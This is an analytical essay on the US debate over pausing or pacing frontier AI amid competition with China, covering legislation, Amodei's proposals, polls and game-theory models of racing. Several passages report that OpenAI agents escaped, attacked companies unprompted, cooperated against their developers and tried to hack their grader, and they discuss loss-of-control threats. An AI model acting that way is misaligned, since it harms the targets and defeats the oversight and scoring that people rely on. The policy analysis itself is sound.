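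The argument from responsibility is weaker when the stakes are extreme. Governments conscript soldiers, and most people accept that a state may impose serious burdens on unwilling people to avoid conquest. A supporter of speed who expects permanent Chinese domination can argue that some harm from AI is such a burden.

Governments that impose burdens on a few people for everyone's benefit usually do it openly and owe those people something. Since the 1980s the United States has run a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines, because the whole country benefits from vaccination while a few people are harmed. If national security requires AI at full speed, the country should likewise compensate the people it injures, but the officials who invoke China have offered no such scheme. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) mentions Sanders's proposal to pay Americans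 $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. This would share the profits, but it would not compensate the injured in particular.

This seems to me​ the strongest of the four arguments against doing nothing.

A company's duty to the person it harmed is much weaker as an argument for a pause, because the company can meet that duty by repairing the product or paying damages.

### China as a pretext

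Raskin calls China "the perfect and easiest excuse" and points out that the United States started the race. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a similar complaint in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), where it described the supposed arms race with China as a way to fend off regulation. Facebook had prepared a similar argument before the current models existed. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate testimony in April 2018, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

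This history does not refute the people who worry about China, because an excuse can still be true. But if the size of America's lead were driving policy, a bigger lead should allow more caution. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump said America was ahead of China "by a lot" and concluded that it must keep things that way. Others conclude that America cannot slow down because its lead is small. When people treat both a large lead and a small one as reasons to oppose every rule, the size of the lead has little effect on the argument.

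### Who is asking for what

Sanders's data-centre bill is the proposal most closely tied to present harms. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth, keep data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and let affected communities reject the centres. The bill has no end date. To address foreign rivals, it would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws.

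The proposal's sponsors defend it by citing present harms, but its formal findings are mostly forecasts. Nearly all of the ten warnings it lists from experts and industry leaders concern the future, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Halting data centre construction would also address some of the present harms much better than others. It would directly limit new demand for electricity, but it would do nothing about deepfakes, because existing data centres would keep running the tools that make them.

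Local governments have gone further than Congress. By March 2026 more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums on data centres, and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to Sanders's office. The moratoriums mostly concern harms that residents can see, involving power, water and land.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, has a different basis. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow a government. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils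 bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors worry mainly about loss of control. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the danger of new bioweapons. The escapes have already happened, but the sponsors treat them mostly as signs of worse to come. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes the same fear behind a similar bill in Britain.

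Yet this bill might affect existing products more than the data-centre bill would. It bans any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can do this, so the bill would apparently outlaw models already in use. Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs.

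Sanders called publicly for an "immediate global PAUSE", but Congress can impose one only on the United States. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not have to wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object, and answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments. That is a good answer to companies that want to police themselves, but it does not address the worry that Chinese companies would carry on. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

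The bill has been in a Senate committee since September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, though Trump could veto it. Casar now also favours a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which would address present harms even less.

AI Now focuses more consistently on present harms. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that talk of future superintelligence distracts from what employers, landlords and governments already do to people with AI. The report mostly calls for firm rules and less concentrated corporate power, not a general pause in training. Those who care most about existing harms therefore tend to ask for regulation, while the broadest demands for a pause come from people who fear a catastrophe.

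### What the public wants

In October 2026, the AP-NORC Center found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That is strong support for slowing down in some form, but the question did not cover whether companies should stop or whether China mattered.

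A few polls have put the choice more directly. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, asked American voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution. The wording favoured that answer, since the careful option also included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Gallup used more neutral wording in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to win the technology competition with China. In that survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. However, the question named no rival, and respondents did not have to say how much of a lead they would give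 up.

Votes are better evidence than polls because they have consequences. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 midterms, and cites a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose building one in their area. Many of those voters may simply not want a large industrial building nearby. Still, these results offer little support for the claim that the public demands speed to beat China.

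### Does harm justify a pause?

The main objection to this position is that evidence of harm does not show that a pause is the remedy. When cars killed people, governments introduced seat belts, licences and crash tests while manufacturers kept designing new models. Sanders's own comparisons face the same objection. He told the Senate in early December that if a toy injured children, the government would investigate its maker, and if a restaurant made its customers sick, the state would shut it down. In both cases the authorities act against the product or business that did the damage, not the whole industry.

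Advocates of a pause answer that piecemeal remedies have arrived late or failed. Harris said that a journalist got past OpenAI's new parental controls in under five minutes. Sanders's office notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to stop development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise. (Anthropic's delay in November came after that accusation.) AI Now would require companies to show that a product is safe before they sell it, instead of leaving the public to discover and prove the harm.

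A conditional pause would similarly change political incentives. At present, a company that dislikes a safety law gains whenever Congress fails to pass one. Under the data-centre bill, the same failure would keep the company's building sites closed, giving it a reason to want the law passed. This is a better argument for a moratorium than the claim that a pause repairs anything by itself.

A Congress that cannot agree on modest rules for chatbots is unlikely to agree to halt a whole industry. The local votes suggest one way around this. A town has power over its own land and can see what is being built there, so it can ban construction outright long before Congress settles the details of more complex rules. But a town can stop only the construction, and the chatbot will keep running from somewhere else.

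## The case for slowing down without stopping

Only a few companies decide how quickly the best AI models improve, and in September 2026 the heads of several of them said they wanted to go slower. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the fullest case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and its November sequel. He accepts much of the argument for staying ahead of China, but he thinks AI companies, including his own, need to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

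Amodei published the first essay four days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". The resignation set off a week of public argument over AI safety, which Mok recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026).

### Two reasons for slowing down now

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models behave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

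Two developments persuaded Amodei that a slowdown was necessary as well as useful. One, he says, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic has said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

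His other reason is the escape of OpenAI's agents that July. They attacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

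The attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes, and Amodei says that similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The botnet is a forecast, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at the dates or the sum. The forecast also depends on how fast defences improve, and Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against carelessly made AI.

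### From one company to the whole world

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They would get offices, badges and company laptops, and check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Without these evaluators, nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic has committed to this step alone, and OpenAI has also agreed to it, ABC News reported.

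The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

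The second step matters most to the argument about China, although it applies only to American companies. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Each of them therefore feels more pressure from its American rivals than from Chinese ones. Congress can relieve the pressure from American rivals by binding all the American companies at once, but it cannot bind Chinese companies. If Amodei's figures are right, much of the haste comes from competition among American companies, which the US government could slow by itself.

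### Five principles and a speed limit

In the second essay Amodei turned this plan into an outline for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
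2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

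Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when it blocks a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June, officials used export-control law to ban two of his company's models.

The most original part is the speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next. If AI became good enough at research for each model to produce its successor in a week, a company with no limit would go through about 52 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to five, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would reduce it to about 17.

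Progress today is much slower than that, and researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait, so the limit should hold back progress much less now than it would during a runaway. But it would be hard to enforce. Anthropic still allows its staff to use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and a discovery about how to make models more reliable can also make them more capable. An evaluator would have to judge whether staff were doing safety and security work or other research.

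The fifth principle has a similar problem, because it requires a way to compare gains in capability with gains in safety. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability, based on how well a model predicts text, but safety has no comparably simple measure.

Besides the 14-day wait and the delay to its next model, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay when rivals are so close. But he describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop them if they became too burdensome. A law would be harder to escape, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised AI legislation. However, Steven Cohen,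 a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto it.

### How much slowing the lead allows

Amodei rejects a full stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the danger depends on how carefully people build it. He says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing safe AI was possible, "we would stop".

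His fear of authoritarian states also limits how far he would slow down. According to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, he thinks democracies can slow their AI only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. He warns that China would then run the risks that American companies had carefully avoided, and that even if nothing went wrong, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones.

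Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that advanced AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Bauschard makes a stronger point by asking what the lead consists of. The country with the best model might not have the most factories, engineers or drones, and Amodei moves quickly from an advantage in AI to military domination.

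A more damaging criticism is that slowing only as far as the lead allows may mean hardly slowing at all. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) says that Amodei's own argument explains why a slowdown is nearly impossible.

Suppose America is nine months ahead. If its companies stopped, China would draw level in nine months. If they instead advanced at two-thirds of China's speed, China would gain four months on them each year and draw level after 27 months. In that time the American companies would have made 18 months' worth of progress, so they would have delayed their AI by nine months. The total delay is the same as if they had stopped, but slowing down spreads it over a longer period, in which safety researchers keep getting newer models to study.

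By Amodei's figures, the lead could allow a delay of 6 to 12 months, but he hopes for one or two years. He therefore needs either a larger lead or an agreement with China, so he combines slowing down with strict export controls on chips, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on distillation. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American models, slowing American development would also slow theirs, and the lead would last longer than in the example. Amodei told CBS News that his plan's "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down too.

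More fundamentally, the rule ties the permitted delay to the size of America's lead rather than to how dangerous its models are, and better export controls would not change that. If China drew level just as the models became hard to control, the rule would allow no slowing when it was most needed. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible does depend on danger, but he made it for Anthropic, not for the United States.

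His defenders can answer that the lead has not run out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants far more caution than Amodei does, and calls Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". But he agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. This seems right for modest measures, since a 60-day wait or a team of evaluators would use up only part of even a six-month lead. It is much less clear that the lead would last through a slowdown long enough to solve the problems Amodei describes.

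### Altman, Zuckerberg and the White House

Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Amodei and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Read literally, the word "American" limits the statement to pressure from other American companies and leaves open what pressure from China might justify. OpenAI had gone further a few days before Amodei's first essay, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, promised that the company would push for mandatory national safety requirements and for international ways of deciding when development "should slow or stop".

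Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News describes his view of AI's future as more optimistic and reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Zuckerberg is more open to outside checks. At the White House later that month, he said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and stressed the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

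He was speaking about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). None of this is legally binding, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Open Magazine reported that officials were considering making it so. Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them.

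Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends something like his embedded evaluators. But its promises concern oversight, not speed, so a company could keep them all without delaying a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Should a company that is winning set the pace?

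If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this objection to Amodei's first essay two weeks before the accord. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. In Karpf's view, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise any part that becomes inconvenient.

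Karpf focuses on the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for those employees' jobs. If they earn as much, the money will come from the industry's own backers. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

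Amodei's second essay answers part of this. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one defecting company is enough to endanger the public. The first essay had called on governments to make evaluators compulsory. The second also called for mandatory tests by agencies or licensed bodies, and for a government power to block models. These measures are close to the outside force that Karpf found missing. But neither essay settles who would pay the evaluators, and until Congress passes a law, Anthropic can end their access at any time.

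Karpf is also right that rules modelled on Anthropic's current practice would suit Anthropic, because its competitors would have to change more, but this is no reason to reject a good rule. Amodei says he wants rivals to copy his company, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits the method works best for the leading company, and that by leading, Anthropic also speeds up the field.

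### Beijing hears containment

China's commerce ministry called the first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) writes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Trump had rejected a slowdown the day before.

The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published more careful criticism. The technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei says he will eventually need China's cooperation while trying to cut off its access to chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a second report in the same paper, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who treated the American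 debate as a pretence. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps running.

Anthropic's delay in November counts against Ma's prediction, though six weeks at one company is a small counterexample. Xiang's complaint is harder to answer because it is a largely accurate description of the plan. Amodei openly wants to hold China back, because each month that export controls delay China lets America slow down by another month without losing its lead.

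Containment and cooperation can coexist. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. But those agreements left both sides with roughly comparable forces. Amodei would be asking China to slow down while it is behind, and to stay behind, so Chinese officials might understandably refuse even if they shared his fear of losing control of AI.

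### What pacing does for people AI is already hurting

Amodei mainly worries about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and his proposed tests reflect this. A chatbot could pass all of them and still flatter a lonely teenager or give bad medical advice. Pacing also leaves existing products on the market. Anthropic's pause on new releases is a small deployment halt and the closest thing to an exception, but the company imposed it to prevent misuse, not to repair damage to ordinary users.

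Amodei leaves those harms mostly to the courts and the states. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should not weaken existing liability, that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, would leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. An injured user would therefore keep existing remedies but gain few new ones.

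Other supporters of slower frontier development might give up some of that protection. Mowshowitz wants states to remain free to regulate the most advanced models, but is open to Congress overriding them on deepfakes and child safety, which he regards as ordinary regulatory questions. Someone whose main concern is present harm would reverse those priorities.

Slowing frontier AI development could still help indirectly, by giving institutions longer to prepare for new kinds of harm. Amodei lists economic disruption among the serious risks and says society needs time to deliberate. But he also expects progress to "still seem fast", so the benefit would be modest.

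Amodei's reason for limiting the slowdown is a weak argument against stricter rules for consumer products, because those rules would barely reduce the lead over China. Someone could accept everything he says about China and still support them.

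## When a pause is stable and when it is not

House Speaker Mike Johnson claims that America cannot pause because China would carry on. This is a claim about incentives, and game theory gives a way to check it. In game theory, a pause is stable if no country could do better by racing while the others keep pausing. A pause could be stable even if every country gave up a lot to maintain it, as long as each preferred it to what would follow if it cheated.

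Some opponents of a pause, such as the think tank NIPP, expect even a mutual pause to collapse because China would gain by breaking it. Each side would gain by cheating if the race were a prisoner's dilemma, so the stability of a pause depends largely on whether the race is one.

### Why racing wins in the usual table

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write the argument for racing as a table of payoffs before they attack it. With the United States and China as the players, and the American payoff first, it looks like this:

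| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. America therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had paused. A promise to pause doesn't change these payoffs, so each side would still gain by breaking it.

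Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong, and they change them in three steps. First, they cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. With this change alone, racing is still the better choice, by 4 to 3 if the rival pauses and by 1 to 0 if the rival races, so even a country that knows a race will probably end badly has no reason to leave it.

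They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to reach AGI may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing and pausing now have the same payoff against a rival that pauses. Finally, they raise the payoff for a mutual pause from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the risk of war as well as the risks from AI.

The result is an assurance game (also called a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game), in which each side prefers to pause if and only if it trusts the other to pause. It has two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both race. The smaller prize and the gains from cooperating produced this change. The danger of racing, which advocates of a pause talk about most, was not enough to produce it.

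### Harm at home

None of these tables includes the damage that AI does to the racing country's own people. Call that damage h, and suppose that a country suffers it if it races and avoids it if it pauses. The original table becomes:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − h |
| **US races** | 4 − h, 0 | 2 − h, 2 − h |

There are three cases:

- If h is below 1, racing is still best whatever the rival does.
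- If h is between 1 and 2, the race becomes an assurance game. With h at 1.5, for example, America prefers pausing to racing by 3 to 2.5 if China pauses, but prefers racing by 0.5 to 0 if China races.
- If h is above 2, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

In the middle case, the table's payoffs make pausing the better choice for America if the probability that China will pause too is above 2 − h. America must therefore be more than 80% confident that China will pause when h is 1.2, but only more than 20% confident when h is 1.8.

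This extension is only an illustration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers as a ranking, so the thresholds of 1 and 2 have no meaning outside the table. Even the middle case depends on the numbers. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If h is then between 2 and 7, each country does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so neither a mutual pause nor a mutual race is stable.

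The size of h also matters only relative to the prize. Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence of harm if one expects the winner to gain permanent domination and the other expects a few months of commercial advantage.

Each country also has its own value of h. If America counts the harm at 1.5 and China ignores it, China will race whatever America does, and America should race too. If America counts the harm at more than 2, it should pause, but China will still race. Domestic harm can therefore justify a unilateral pause without giving the rival a reason to join. All of this assumes that pausing removes the harm, which a training pause might not do.

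### A danger that both sides share

Unlike domestic harm, loss of control can hurt a country even when only its rival has raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model around this feature in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation.

Two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added risk of catastrophe.

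When both stay at the baseline, each has an even chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, but it also pays c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and the slower country has a 25% chance. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared danger costs less than 2, both countries accelerate. If it costs more, mutual restraint is stable.

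In this model a country should never hold back alone, however terrible the catastrophe, because it incurs c anyway once its rival accelerates. This conclusion assumes that two reckless countries create no more danger than one. If a second racer added to the danger, slowing down alone would reduce it and might be worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change. Their cautious option is to keep developing at an ordinary speed, so their results apply more directly to pacing than to a full stop.

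In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose the temptation to accelerate alone is worth 1 after subtracting the shared cost. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable when it pays at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint must pay at least 1 more per round.

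In the model, the harm that rushed products already do to people would lower the returns from accelerating in every round. By this reasoning, such harm does most to sustain restraint while AGI is distant. It matters less as AGI gets closer, so it may do little to slow the last stretch of a race.

The threat of retaliation can also help keep a pause stable. Suppose both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat can keep both from accelerating, as long as each does better per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. Each must also be able to detect the other's cheating. In a later set of RAND models, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

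### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who thinks the prize is decisive must also think the shared danger is very large. They focus on superintelligence and accept, for the sake of argument, that it would let its owner overpower any other state. From this they draw three conclusions:

- A nuclear-armed rival might attack American data centres before the project succeeded.
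- A system able to defeat every army would be ruinous if it escaped control. A decisive lead also requires very rapid improvement, which leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.
- Whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy.

These arguments are effective because they start from what supporters of speed already assume about superintelligence. Supporters can avoid them by arguing that superintelligence would be less powerful, but then losing the race would also matter less.

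Katzke and Futerman conclude that whether countries race depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. They assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. This is why they say verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

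The low figure comes mainly from the 2 they assign to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to be 50% confident. If it were worth 11, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and no amount of trust would help. A government that is sure it can control superintelligence might well prefer owning it alone to a mutual pause. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think such confidence would be foolish, but a government could still act on it.

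One of their own examples shows how a government could race while fearing disaster. Suppose the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about the country's survival will build. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back, even though it still cared only about survival and feared China as much as before.

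### Why close races are dangerous

So far each country has had only two choices and an equal chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams that differ in ability and choose how careful to be.

Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Teams also vary in enmity, and at maximum enmity a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

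When every team knows every other team's ability, the best team wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. At maximum enmity, its safety level equals its lead over the second-best team. A lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the winner be completely safe. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead is similar.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster at maximum enmity, when abilities range from 0 to 2:

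| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous here because each cautious team is more likely to lose to at least one rival. Knowing the teams' abilities also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to cut corners. There are exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and halving it would cut the 42% to 23%.

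The result about knowledge seems to count against verification, since inspectors might reveal how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. Inspectors would reveal less if they reported only whether a country had kept to an agreed limit, rather than publishing how capable its best model is.

A bigger weakness is that in this model, disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every competitor gets zero after a disaster. At maximum enmity, a team also gets zero when a rival succeeds, so a team that expects to lose would be no worse off after a disaster. Most people who want a pause think human extinction would be much worse than coming second.

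### A leader and a follower

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat. In their model, two states either race to superintelligence or pause, and five quantities determine what each should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
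- The cost of losing control, C, uses the value of a safe win as its unit. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unpredictable the race is. When it is low, even a small gap nearly decides the outcome.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

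If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp is the exponential function. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ.

Writing r for the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The first part covers winning and the second covers the rival winning, in each case either safely or with a catastrophe. Comparing the payoffs for racing and pausing gives two thresholds. In both, s is the safety level of a racing state, and Q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

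Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × Q − 1

Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × Q − 1

With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 in a winner-takes-all race between two level states. Racing alone then multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5 and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Some of those wins end in catastrophe, so its chance of a safe win rises by 19.5 points, to 69.5%, while the chance of catastrophe rises from 0 to 12.3%. Racing alone therefore leaves the state worse off if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and a mutual pause is then stable.

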